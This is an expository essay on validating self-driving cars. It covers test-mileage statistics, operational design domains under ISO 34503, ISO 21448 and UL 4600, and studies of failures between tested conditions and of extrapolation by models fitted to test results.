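In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to deaths on American roads. Human drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 fatalities.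 Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to show an acceptable injury rate.

Fleets have grown since then. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Waymo's published totals of 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of December 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. At that pace, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in under two years. But Waymo drove these miles after first deciding to let the cars drive alone, so they could not have informed that decision. They also cover several cities and software versions, whose failure rates may differ, while the 3/*n* rule assumes a single rate.

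*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO 21448, an international safety standard, applies the rule to automatic emergency braking. In the standard's example, the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Showing this with 95% confidence requires a test distance about three times the average distance between those collisions. If the system brakes without cause even once over that distance, it fails the test.

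After a failure, the testers cannot keep driving until the numbers look better, because that would let too many bad systems pass. They could plan from the start to allow one failure, but the 3 would become about 4.7, which would raise the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example from 275 million to about 435 million miles. If the developers change the system after a failure, they may have to start again from zero.

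Assessors can also start from prior beliefs about the system and update them as results come in, but this does not always limit how much a failure reduces their confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) models several conservative assessors, and one of them loses all confidence after a single failure.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the amount of test driving needed. One takes into account that some failures do no harm. If only one in ten unnecessary brakings leads to a collision, the acceptable rate of unnecessary braking is ten times higher and the test distance is a tenth as long. Others use simulation, or routes chosen to produce more difficult situations. The reviewers concluded that every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace road testing.

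### Writing a domain down

Testing is expensive, so developers have a strong reason to keep the domain small. They also need to describe it precisely. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) provides a common vocabulary for this. It divides conditions into scenery (such as road type and junctions), environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic), then divides each category into finer attributes with measurable limits.

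A domain for part of the foggy mountain region might look like this. The rain and speed limits are examples from the standard, and the rest are invented.

| Attribute | Limit |
|---|---|
| Area | Inside a mapped boundary, except the summit road |
| Curves | Radius of at least 50 meters |
| Visibility | At least 200 meters |
| Rain | Light only, under 2.5 millimeters per hour |
| Speed | Up to 70 km/h when dry, 40 km/h in rain |

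The last row is conditional, which shows that the domain does not have to be a fixed range for each variable. A developer could similarly permit thicker fog for Car A only on straighter roads.

Broad terms commit the developer to more than they might seem to. Under ISO 34503, a developer who lists "rain" without further detail includes every kind of rain, and one who lists a zone includes everything in it that they do not explicitly exclude.

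The standard distinguishes the ODD, which describes the car, from the *target operational domain*, which describes the place where the car will work. A town may get snow in January even if the car's ODD excludes snow. The standard also states that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain. It does not set test procedures or monitoring requirements.

### Known hazards, unknown hazards and the safety case

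ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns dangers that arise even though no part of the car has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to detect a pedestrian in fog. The standard's term for the fog is a *triggering condition*.

As *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains, the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Take the team that tested Car A on one factor at a time, and treat each cell as a scenario:

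| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 7 cells | 0 cells |
| Unknown | 3 cells | 6 cells |

The team can see only the top row, where everything looks fine. If it tests the other nine cells, it will find the six hazardous ones. It can then improve the car or exclude those conditions from its domain.

Developers can never be sure they have found every hazard. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the standard therefore requires them to evaluate known scenarios explicitly and to show through statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. They must also consider how often a scenario occurs and how much harm it could do, since one common hazard can matter more than several rare ones. Betschinske and colleagues list long-term fleet tests and exploratory driving among the recommended methods. Developers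 must also keep monitoring the cars after release.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to combine all this evidence in a *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. For the mountain region, the main claim might be that the car is acceptably safe within the limits in the table. The developer would then need evidence for the claims that support it, for example that the car can see far enough to stop and can tell when visibility drops below 200 meters.

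The standard requires the argument to cover topics including risk analysis, testing and the system's whole life cycle. But it sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, said, "We're standardizing the safety case." The standard's checklists are deliberately open-ended, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. A developer could probably include a forecast from a fitted surface as evidence, but would have to defend the assumptions behind it.

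### Keeping the car inside its domain

A domain does not protect anyone if the car can leave it undetected. Older safety standards often relied on a human operator to stay within the limits, such as a pilot who decides not to fly in a storm. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car must enforce its own limits. It should not start a journey that would take it outside the domain, and it needs a safe response if conditions change suddenly on the way.

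ISO 34503 describes the basic process. The car compares its current conditions with the written limits and tries to predict when it will cross one, so that it has time to react. It can then slow down, switch to a more limited mode, ask a person to take over, or stop. The choice depends partly on the level of automation. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI fails to deliver?* explains that a Level 3 car can hand over to its driver, while a Level 4 car has to find a safe place to stop by itself.

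Neither handing control to the driver nor stopping is always safe. No driver could keep up with handovers as frequent as those in Gurău and colleagues' tests. Stopping can cause trouble for other people. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, some in a single small district with many emergency calls.

The worst case is that the car does not detect the change, as in the crashes in glare and dust that NHTSA is investigating. Suppose 1% of journeys run into fog beyond the limit, the monitor misses the fog on 5% of these, and the car crashes 20% of the time when that happens. The added risk of a crash is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 in 10,000 journeys, which is as much as our operator can accept from all causes together.

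The 20% failure rate is also a problem because it applies outside the domain, where the developer has promised not to make forecasts. A cautious developer would assume that the car always crashes there. The monitor could then miss only 1% of the foggy journeys, and by the 3/*n* rule it would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that it was good enough. So even a developer who never intends the car to drive outside the domain needs tests just beyond its boundary. ISO 34503 recommends testing inside the domain, across its boundary and beyond it.

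Driver-assistance systems also depend on the driver. Koopman and Widen describe at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles that injured 15 people and killed one. The system that was eventually recalled did not restrict its use to the conditions it was designed for, and it did too little to keep the driver's attention on the road.

### Adding new weather or a new city

Fraunhofer IKS recommends starting with a small set of tested conditions, such as fixed routes at certain times of day, and adding more as tests show they are safe. The two ISO standards suggest that, to add light snow, the developer would include it in the written domain with a measurable limit and create test scenarios on both sides of that limit. During road trials, a safety operator could watch the conditions in case the car's own monitor misses something. The developer would then update the safety case and keep checking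 its estimate of the risk once the service is open.

A new city is harder to define because many things change at once. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026), a study of formal verification for steering software, treats a simulated highway and a simulated city road as two separate domains. By that standard, a new city would contain many new domains, and the operator would need new evidence for each.

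Waymo's crash records suggest that the caution is reasonable. The liability-pricing paper gives reported crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 and estimates the miles driven in each city, from which we can calculate a rate:

| City | Reported crashes | Estimated million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.62 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.37 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.72 | 7.2 |
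| Austin | 74 | 7.29 | 10.2 |

A forecast for San Francisco based on the Phoenix rate would have predicted fewer than half the crashes that occurred. These figures are rough, and they include crashes that other drivers caused. The paper estimated each city's miles from its share of all Waymo's driving up to the end of 2025, which probably overstates Austin's rate because service there is newer. Still, the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco is large enough that a good record in one city is weak evidence of the crash rate in another.

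Several laws require operators to declare their operating conditions before they can expand. The 2021 UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to describe the operational design domain. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties each authorization to particular locations and circumstances. California requires companies that offer driverless service to state their domain and certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside it. US federal vehicle standards mostly test specific features of conventional cars, according to Koopman and Widen, and NHTSA tends to intervene when it finds a pattern of crashes.

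### A domain label is also a forecast

Critics can argue that this approach also depends on forecasts. "Light rain" covers everything from a drizzle to 2.5 millimeters per hour, and nobody has tested that whole range on every road and at every temperature and time of day in the domain. A developer who declares the car safe in light rain is in effect using a very simple performance surface, in which performance is acceptable everywhere inside the boundary and unknown everywhere outside it. Unlike a Gaussian process, this surface doesn't show greater uncertainty for conditions inside the boundary that are far from any test.

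If the test journeys are a random sample of the journeys the car will make, the 3/*n* bound applies to the average failure rate across the journeys it will make. The bound requires no assumption about how performance changes with rain, so it works even if the car has strange and abrupt weaknesses that a fitted surface could miss.

But the bound applies only to the average, and only while the mix of journeys stays the same. Suppose a car has completed 30,000 journeys without a failure, 300 of them in rain close to the limit. Its average failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, but in the heavier rain it could be as high as 1%. If a wet season then raises the share of such journeys from 1% to 20%, the average rate could be about 0.2%, 20 times the original bound, even though the car never left its domain. Splitting light rain into narrower bands would help, but each band would need its own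 30,000 journeys to establish the same bound.

A developer can combine the approaches by using forecasts to shrink the domain but not to enlarge it. If a surface predicts trouble in light rain at dusk, the developer excludes those conditions until tests show they are safe. If it predicts success in heavy rain, the developer tests there before changing the written limit. A mistaken warning would then reduce service somewhat, while a mistaken prediction of success would lead to some extra tests. This seems better than ignoring forecasts, but it still allows the car to drive in untested conditions inside the domain when neither the tests nor the forecasts have revealed a problem.

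## Whether a system can fail between conditions it passes

A developer whose car has passed tests in clear air and in thick fog will probably assume it can also handle light fog. Written domains and fitted surfaces both rely on this kind of assumption. It is safe if performance changes gradually, if more fog never improves performance, and if factors that cause no trouble separately cause none together. Recent studies have found exceptions to all three patterns, though some are weaker than they first appear.

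### Checking every strength of fog at once

Ghalan and colleagues at Western Michigan University looked for failures in conditions between the tested ones, without driving the car in those conditions. In September 2026 they reported on small neural networks that steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 using one front camera. A separate controller held the speed at 20 mph, so the network only had to keep the car in its lane.

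They used two roads in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One was a highway, and the other was an arterial (a main city road) with tighter bends. For each road they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. Low sun was a harsh condition on the arterial because hills put the whole road in shadow and there was no artificial light.

The lane was 3.5 meters wide and the car was 2.16 meters wide, so a centered car had 0.67 meters (2.19 feet) on each side. If the car's center strayed farther than that from the center of the lane, part of the car was outside the lane.

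To cover every strength of fog between none and full, the researchers captured pairs of images from the same camera position, one clear and one foggy. They then blended each pair pixel by pixel:

blended image = clear image + *s* × (foggy image − clear image)

A pixel with a brightness of 0.2 in clear air and 0.6 in full fog has a brightness of 0.4 when *s* is 0.5. One number, *s*, now sets the fog level anywhere from clear to full. They had first tried a standard fog formula, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog.

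*Bound propagation* calculates limits that a network's output cannot exceed for any input in a given range. A toy network might have the steering output max(0, 2*s*) − max(0, 4*s* − 2), where *s* runs from 0 in clear air to 1 in full fog. The output is 0 at both ends, so tests there would find nothing wrong, but it is 1 at *s* = 0.5.

We can find limits on this network's output without trying individual values of *s*. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 2, so the output lies between −2 and 2. These limits are correct but loose. If we split the range of *s* into quarters and repeat the calculation for each, the overall limits tighten to −0.5 and 1.5.

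Ghalan and colleagues split the range into 16 pieces and used the CROWN algorithm, which gets tighter limits by tracking sloping lines instead of fixed ranges. The limits may be wider than the true range of steering outputs but never narrower, so if they lie inside the tolerance, the network's steering is within tolerance for every blended image. Limits that fall outside the tolerance are inconclusive, because the steering may exceed the tolerance or the limits may just be loose.

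The tolerance comes from the room in the lane. A steady steering error turns the car a little more each second, so its sideways drift grows with the square of time:

drift = speed² × time² × steering error / (2 × wheelbase)

At this speed, a steering error of about 0.84° uses up the 0.67-meter margin in 1.85 seconds. For each condition, the researchers averaged the change in steering over the lap and divided the average by this tolerance to get the computed bias. The network gets a certificate if the bias is guaranteed to stay between −1 and 1.

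They chose the 1.85 seconds by looking at when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, so some of the agreement between the calculation and the driving there is built in. However, the highway verdicts stay the same over a fairly wide range of times. They used the same figure on the arterial without refitting it.

### What the car did and what the calculation found

The researchers also had each network drive three laps in each condition at full strength. The table gives the car's maximum distance from the lane center, then the calculation's result. It omits clear conditions, where the computed bias is zero by definition.

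| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 1.32 ft, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed | 0.37 ft, certified | 0.85 ft, certified | 0.54 ft, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed | 1.95 ft, not certified | 1.00 ft, not certified | 2.19 ft, certified |

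The calculation matched the driving in all six highway cases and in four of the six on the arterial. The most interesting figures are for the clear-trained network on the arterial:

| Condition | Computed bias at full strength | Worst computed bias at any one strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at strength 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at strength 0.60 |

In both conditions, the bias was over tolerance at an intermediate strength but within it at full strength. A response that rises and then falls like this is *non-monotonic*. Anyone who calculated the bias only for clear air and full fog would have certified the network.

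But the researchers computed the results for intermediate strengths rather than measuring them in driving tests. The network also left its lane on every lap at full fog and at full low sun, so an ordinary driving test would have caught the problem. The example therefore doesn't show a car passing at both ends of a range and crashing in between.

The failures at full strength are also a problem for the calculation, which treated biases of 0.69 and 0.37 as safe. The averaging may explain the mismatch. If a network drifts left on one bend and right on another, the errors cancel in the lap average, but the car can leave its lane on either bend.

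The fog result is only 1% over the tolerance, so it is weak evidence. The low-sun result is much stronger evidence that a network's steering can be worse at an intermediate strength. On the arterial, the worst strength was well short of full in four of the six cases, but on the highway it was full strength in all six. However, a blend differs somewhat from milder weather, because very distant objects would still vanish in fog of half the density but keep half their contrast in a half-strength blend.

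### Why a network that passed its laps got no certificate

The mixed-trained network stayed in its lane on the arterial in fog and at night, but the calculation did not certify it. The results can differ because the fog on a driven lap has the same strength all along the road, while the calculation lets the strength vary from place to place and searches for the pattern that pushes the steering furthest in one direction.

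Suppose there are only two places on the road. Light fog shifts the steering by +1.2 at the first and −0.8 at the second, for an average of 0.2. Thick fog shifts it by −0.6 and +1.2, for an average of 0.3. Both averages are well within tolerance, but light fog at the first place and thick fog at the second give an average of 1.2, which exceeds it.

The arterial had 133 such places. Trying ten strengths at each would take 10¹³³ laps, whereas the calculation took a few minutes. It found patterns with a bias of 1.179 in fog and −1.210 at night. These patterns actually pushed the network's steering out of tolerance, so loose limits did not cause the refusal.

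Such patterns are possible on a real road but unlikely. The places were about 14 meters apart, and fog would have to thicken and thin between them in one of these patterns. Changes in light at night seem more plausible, since street lamps leave a road alternately bright and dark, but every patch would still have to make the car veer in the same direction.

A certificate is also a poor guide to how close the car came to the edge of its lane. The network was certified for low sun, where it strayed 2.19 feet and used all the available room, but not for night, where it strayed only 1.00 foot. The calculation counts only the change from clear conditions, in which this network already strayed 1.30 feet.

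### Factors that do more harm together

The second way to fail between passed conditions is through a combination. Suppose a car has these success rates:

| Invented success rates | Gentle bend | Tight bend |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 90% |
| Fog | 93% | 60% |

Fog lowers the success rate by 5 points on gentle bends and by 30 on tight ones. The *main effect* of fog is the average of the two, 17.5 points. The *interaction* between fog and bends is the difference between them, 25 points. Without the interaction, fog would lower the rate by 5 points on any bend, and the success rate in fog on tight bends would be 85% instead of 60%. A team that varied one factor at a time would measure every success rate except that one, and would probably forecast 85%.

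The steering networks appear to show this kind of interaction. These are the greatest distances that the clear-trained networks strayed:

| Clear-trained networks | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.91 ft | 1.32 ft |
| Arterial | 1.37 ft | Left lane |

If the effects of fog and road were additive, the car would have strayed 1.78 feet on the foggy arterial and stayed in its lane. With the mixed-trained networks, the car strayed 1.95 feet rather than the predicted 1.28, a smaller discrepancy in the same direction.

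The obvious explanation is that fog does more harm on tight bends, since the tightest bends on the arterial had a radius of 22 to 27 meters, compared with 45 to 63 on the highway. Ghalan and colleagues ruled out network size and image resolution as the cause. They also trained 16 more mixed-condition networks for the arterial and tested them over 83 laps to a stricter standard. No network passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

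However, each road had its own networks, and the roads differed in more than their tightest bends. About 74–79% of the arterial's length was straight, compared with 51–56% of the highway's, so a developer who measured the share of road that curves, instead of the tightest radius, would have expected the arterial to be easier. To isolate the effect of bends, testers would need to run the same network on bends of several radii in several strengths of fog.

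A system can fail in the untested corner without any interaction between the conditions. Car A's rule only adds the two grades together, but the car fails on foggy hairpins because the total exceeds a limit. In what may be a real example from Li and colleagues, the detector YOLO11s met its required score on a street photograph with slight fog or slight darkening, but not with both. However, the photograph contained only four vehicles, so missing a single one was enough to change the result.

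Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested combinations more systematically at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph in 972 scenarios, covering every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. The researchers averaged the confidence of five detection programs and required it to reach 0.75 while the car was still 25.55 meters away, the distance it needed to stop.

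For one of the programs, YOLOv8, they checked pairs of weather factors and found that results varied most when the densest fog met the lowest sun. They also describe several cases in which a parked ambulance partly hid the sign:

| Conditions, with the ambulance | Distance at which confidence held above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear, daylight | 13.6 m |
| Heavy rain, dark | About 12.6 m |
| Heavy rain, some cloud, daylight | About 11–12 m |
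| Moderate rain and fog, heavy cloud, dark | About 11–12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues say that several challenges compounded in the last case. But the ambulance alone had already cut the detection distance to about half of what was needed, and bad weather cut it by only another meter or two. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't establish how large the interaction is in general. They are still a reason to check the effect of each factor separately before blaming the combination.

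### The same turn, passed and failed

Driving models have trouble with turns even in good weather. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested seven models on 269 ordinary left and right turns, in three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. In two of the simulators, models failed 1.4 to 7.4 times as often per kilometer in turns as on straight road, depending on the model. In one of those two, four models passed 33–56% of the turns but 87–91% of equally long straight stretches.

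This is a main effect of turning, and the study did not vary the weather. In the third simulator, the study also had each model drive every turn from eight starts that differed slightly in position, direction or speed. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23–41% of the turns, and one did so on 69%. Repeating a run gave the same outcome, so the differences in outcome were not random.

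The starting differences had mostly disappeared before the car reached the junction. Passes and failures differed in the car's heading inside the junction. To test this, Gao and colleagues selected turns that a model normally passed and rotated the car slightly as it entered the junction. The table shows how many of these turns the model then failed.

| Rotation at the entry | garage | The researchers' own model | WA-JEPA |
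|---|---|---|---|
| 2° inward | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4° inward | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 6° inward | 4 of 17 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4° outward | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

The first two models failed gradually more often as the car was rotated further inward, but never when it was rotated outward. WA-JEPA failed when the car was rotated outward but not inward, so testers who only rotated cars inward would have found nothing wrong with it. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimeters caused one failure in 176 runs.

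Small corrections could also rescue failed turns. Rotating each planned path by the car's heading error, typically less than 2°, rescued 7 of 10 failed turns for garage, 9 of 19 for the researchers' own model, and 20 of 42 for a group of three models. Rotating the paths by the same amount in a random direction rescued 0, 2 and 1, respectively.

A performance grid would include the radius of the turn and perhaps the fog, but not a heading error of a few degrees that the car made a second earlier. One successful pass is therefore weak evidence that the car can handle a particular bend, even in identical weather. A success rate over several starts is much more informative.

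### Mapping where a car tries and where it succeeds

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) vary one factor in a driving scene, such as the width of a gap, and hold the rest constant. They measure commitment, the share of runs in which the car attempts the passage, and competence, the share in which it gets through without contact. Each measure gives a curve, and the boundary is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The two curves and their boundaries make up a *failure-boundary profile*.

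They tested seven driving agents in seven series of CARLA scenes. In one series, two parked cars narrowed the road from 3.64 meters to nothing in 12 steps, with three runs at each. The test car was 1.84 meters wide. These are the boundaries for six of the agents (the seventh, PlanT 2.0, came in three versions):

| Agent | Usually attempts gaps wider than | Usually gets through cleanly above |
|---|---|---|
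| Scripted expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m |
| BridgeDrive | No boundary | 2.90 m |
| SimLingo | No boundary | 3.38 m |

TFv6 is cautious at about the right widths, since it stops attempting gaps at almost the same width at which it can no longer get through them. BridgeDrive and SimLingo attempted every gap, including the completely closed one, so their commitment curves are flat and have no boundary.

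Other curves have a boundary that the tests did not reach. When a vending machine stuck out into the lane by 0.49 to 0.68 meters, the scripted expert hit it in all 36 runs, although there was always room to pass. The expert must start avoiding the machine at some smaller depth, but these tests cannot show where. Bulat and colleagues label such cases instead of using the fitted curve to estimate the boundary. When every run fails, interpolating within the tested range is easy, but it does not help find the conditions in which the car is safe.

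The boundary also depended on what formed the gap. In another series, a vending machine and street barriers narrowed the road instead of parked cars:

| Narrowest gap usually passed cleanly | Parked cars | Vending machine and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 3.38 m | 2.44 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.51 m | 2.85 m |

At 2.7 meters, SimLingo would probably clear the barriers and hit the cars, and HiP-AD would do the reverse. Width and obstacle type interact strongly, so a developer who recorded only the width would get contradictory results.

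In some profiles, performance neither steadily improved nor steadily worsened. When a vending machine and two bins stuck out into an otherwise open road, TFv6 did not drive past them in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing was in its lane. It drove past them in all three runs only when they stuck out the furthest. The type of object may be the reason. In a separate series with 14 different objects, all sticking out by half a meter, TFv6 failed to drive past the vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each, but it always drove past the other 12.

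The most irregular profiles came from left turns across oncoming traffic. TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo collided at long gaps as well as short ones when traffic speed varied. TFv6's estimated boundary was a gap of 2.87 seconds, but the 95% interval ran from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds, which covers most of the range tested.

Part of this irregularity is probably chance, because there were only three runs per condition and CARLA runs are not exactly repeatable. An agent that crosses safely 80% of the time at every gap still has about a 10% chance of failing at least two of three runs at any given gap, and about a 70% chance of doing so at one or more of 11 gaps. TFv6's perfect record at the deepest intrusion could also be luck. If it had the same 44% chance of passing at every depth, it would more likely than not pass all three runs at one or more depths. The results are good evidence that TFv6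 often refused easy passages, but not that it did better at hard ones.

### Where performance changes smoothly

The best evidence for smooth performance is still the detector study by Li and colleagues, in which a fitted surface made very few errors between grid points. For one mix between grid points, with fog, darkness and rain each at a third of full strength, the surface predicted a score of 0.687 for YOLO11s, and the measured score was 0.680.

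Each of those scores summarizes thousands of photographs, which hides changes from one photograph to the next. Li and colleagues compared consecutive frames from the same drives and found that the verdict changed in 11% of pairs in clear weather and 17% in moderate fog. Vassilev and colleagues found that YOLOv8's confidence, averaged over many scenarios, fell steadily as fog increased from 0% to 33% and 67%. But in one rainy night approach to the stop sign, the programs' average confidence rose to 0.68, dropped to 0.55 three meters later and then recovered. An average over many scenarios is useful for choosing a detector, but a car that has begun to brake depends on the detections in that one approach.

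Even when performance declines smoothly, it can be hard to estimate between tested conditions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to videos of drones and compared a detector trained on clear images with one of the same type trained on both clear and foggy images. The scores below are mean average precision (1 is perfect), averaged over three training runs.

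| Fog coefficient | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.365 |
| 0.12 | 0.038 | 0.243 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Both detectors got worse at every step, but a tester who measured only clear air and the thickest fog would still misjudge the midpoint, 0.07, by drawing a straight line between them. The line would give 0.295 for the clear-trained detector, which is far too high, and 0.304 for the other, which is far too low. The first loses most of its performance early and the second loses most of it late, so no single correction would work for both.

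The clear-trained detector lost 0.194 between clear air and the lightest fog, more than in any other step, and Levy Birkental and colleagues say that the steepest drop comes at the onset of fog. But that step is five times as wide as the others. The average loss per 0.01 of fog coefficient was about 0.04 in that step and 0.095 in the next. Performance may stay high in very thin fog and then drop sharply, and only tests at fog coefficients below 0.05 could show whether it does.

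### How far apart the tests can be

If we know how quickly a score can change, we can calculate a safe distance between tests. Suppose two neighboring tests beat the requirement by *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the score cannot change by more than *S* per unit of the factor. It cannot fall below the requirement between them if:

distance between tests ≤ (*m*₁ + *m*₂) / *S*

For the clear-trained drone detector, the steepest measured loss was 0.095 per 0.01 of fog coefficient, so *S* is about 9.5. If both tests beat the requirement by 0.05, their fog coefficients can be about 0.01 apart. The researchers used this spacing in thicker fog, but their first step was much larger. In very thick fog, where the detector's performance can barely fall further, a few tests are enough. The rule's weakness is that testers have to estimate *S* from the tests themselves, and a sudden drop between two tests would make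 the estimate too low.

Nine levels per factor were close enough for detector scores averaged over thousands of photographs. A developer with similar data could start with fewer levels and add tests near the boundary. For combinations of factors, the most important tests are at the corners, where every factor is at an extreme level. With two factors, a test at the worst level of both will reveal an interaction that one-factor tests would miss, however many are run.

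The steering result shows why the middle of the range needs testing even when both ends pass. If the failing strengths cover a tenth of the range, evenly spaced tests a quarter of the range apart have only a 40% chance of hitting them. Tests a tenth of the range apart would be sure to hit them, but would require 11 tests for one factor and 121 for two. Bound propagation could reduce the work by identifying strengths to test by driving, such as 0.60 for low sun. Ghalan and colleagues plan to test the failures it predicts. However, bound propagation requires access to the network's weights and takes more computation for larger networks, which is why they used such small ones.

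Closer spacing would not help much with turns or oncoming traffic. For turns, testers need several starts in each condition, with small errors in both directions. For oncoming traffic, they need more runs at each gap to tell a real dip from bad luck. With three runs per condition, testing all seven agents took Bulat and colleagues about 220 hours on one graphics processor. Thirty runs per condition would take about three months, so a developer would do better to repeat a few important gaps many times than to add new ones.

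## What forecasts are worth outside the tested range

More tests between clear air and fog 3 improve forecasts inside that range, but they provide very little evidence about fog 4 or about a factor nobody recorded. Forecasts for those conditions depend mainly on the forecaster's assumptions, and conflicting assumptions can fit the same test results perfectly.

### Two rules that fit every test

Car A succeeds when its fog and bend grades add up to 3 or less. The grid results fit equally well with a second rule, under which the car succeeds on any straight road and follows the first rule on other roads. A straight road has a bend grade of 0, so its total never exceeds 3 in the tested range, and the two rules give the same result in all 16 cells. At fog 4 on a straight road, the car would fail under the first rule and succeed under the second.

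Repeating the 16 tests would not help, because every result is equally likely under both rules. A forecaster who starts with even odds will still have even odds after a million journeys. The original rule is shorter, but that is weak evidence that it describes the car, since both rules fit plausible designs. A car that needs to see far ahead will fail in dense enough fog even on a straight road, while a car that follows the lane markings just in front of its bumper may need a long view only for bends.

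### What each model forecasts past its data

The models from earlier sections all give a forecast for fog 4 anyway. The table shows forecast success rates for Car A on a straight road.

| Model fitted to Car A's grid | Fog 3 (tested) | Fog 4 | Fog 5 | Fog 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic curve | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 74% | 63% | 63% |

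Every question in the decision tree has the same answer at fog 4 or fog 40 as at fog 3, the edge of the grid, so the tree's prediction stays the same at every higher fog level.

The logistic curve continues its trend. This one gives the car a single allowance of 3.5 for fog and bends together:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−4 × (3.5 − fog − bend)))

The curve forecasts failure on straight roads in fog because the modeler assumed that fog uses up the allowance there as it does on bends. A curve with an exception for straight roads would forecast success.

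Far from the tested conditions, a Gaussian process forecast returns to the modeler's starting guess, which in this example is Car A's average of 62.5%. Suppose fog is rescaled so that the tested range runs from 0 to 1, and the kernel's length scale is 0.24. The correlation with a test result falls to 0.61 at a distance of 0.24 and to 0.01 at 0.72. Fog 5 is 0.67 beyond the last test, so its forecast is almost entirely the starting guess. A modeler who started from 90% would have forecast about 90%. *Inference at the data's edge* (2024) describes the starting guess as an assumption about what to expect without any data.

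Other common models behave similarly. In a simple comparison in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020), linear regression continued the trend and support vector regression drifted back to the average of the data. When the true relationship was curved, neither extrapolated correctly, and a random forest didn't either. Neural networks built from the widely used ReLU units continue in a straight line, as *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains, so they go wrong wherever the real relationship keeps curving.

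### When the stated uncertainty is too small

The uncertainty in a Gaussian process grows with distance from the tests, which is a useful warning, but it can't exceed the uncertainty the modeler started with. If the modeler expects a detector to score 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the forecast for fog far denser than any tested will be the same, and a true score of 0.20 would be five standard deviations away.

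Abrupt changes are especially hard to predict. A car's braking distance on a wet road may hardly change between 10°C and 2°C, and no one could tell from those results alone that the water freezes at 0°C.

*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) used two physics datasets in which a material's behavior changes at a certain temperature. It fitted Gaussian processes to data from above the transition and forecast values below it. In the fitted range, almost every true value was within two standard deviations of the forecast. Below the transition, the squared errors were about ten times the stated variance on one dataset and five times on the other, so typical errors were two to three times the stated standard deviation. The variance was still higher where the errors were larger, so it could help identify the worst forecasts but not estimate the size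 of their errors.

The choice of kernel can make this worse. The earlier formula uses the Gaussian kernel, which *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) argues is the most brittle of the common ones. It assumes the function is so smooth that results from one small region can count as evidence about the whole function, which can make the estimated uncertainty too small in large untested gaps. Kernels that allow rougher functions, such as the Matérn family, gave much larger variances in the paper's example.

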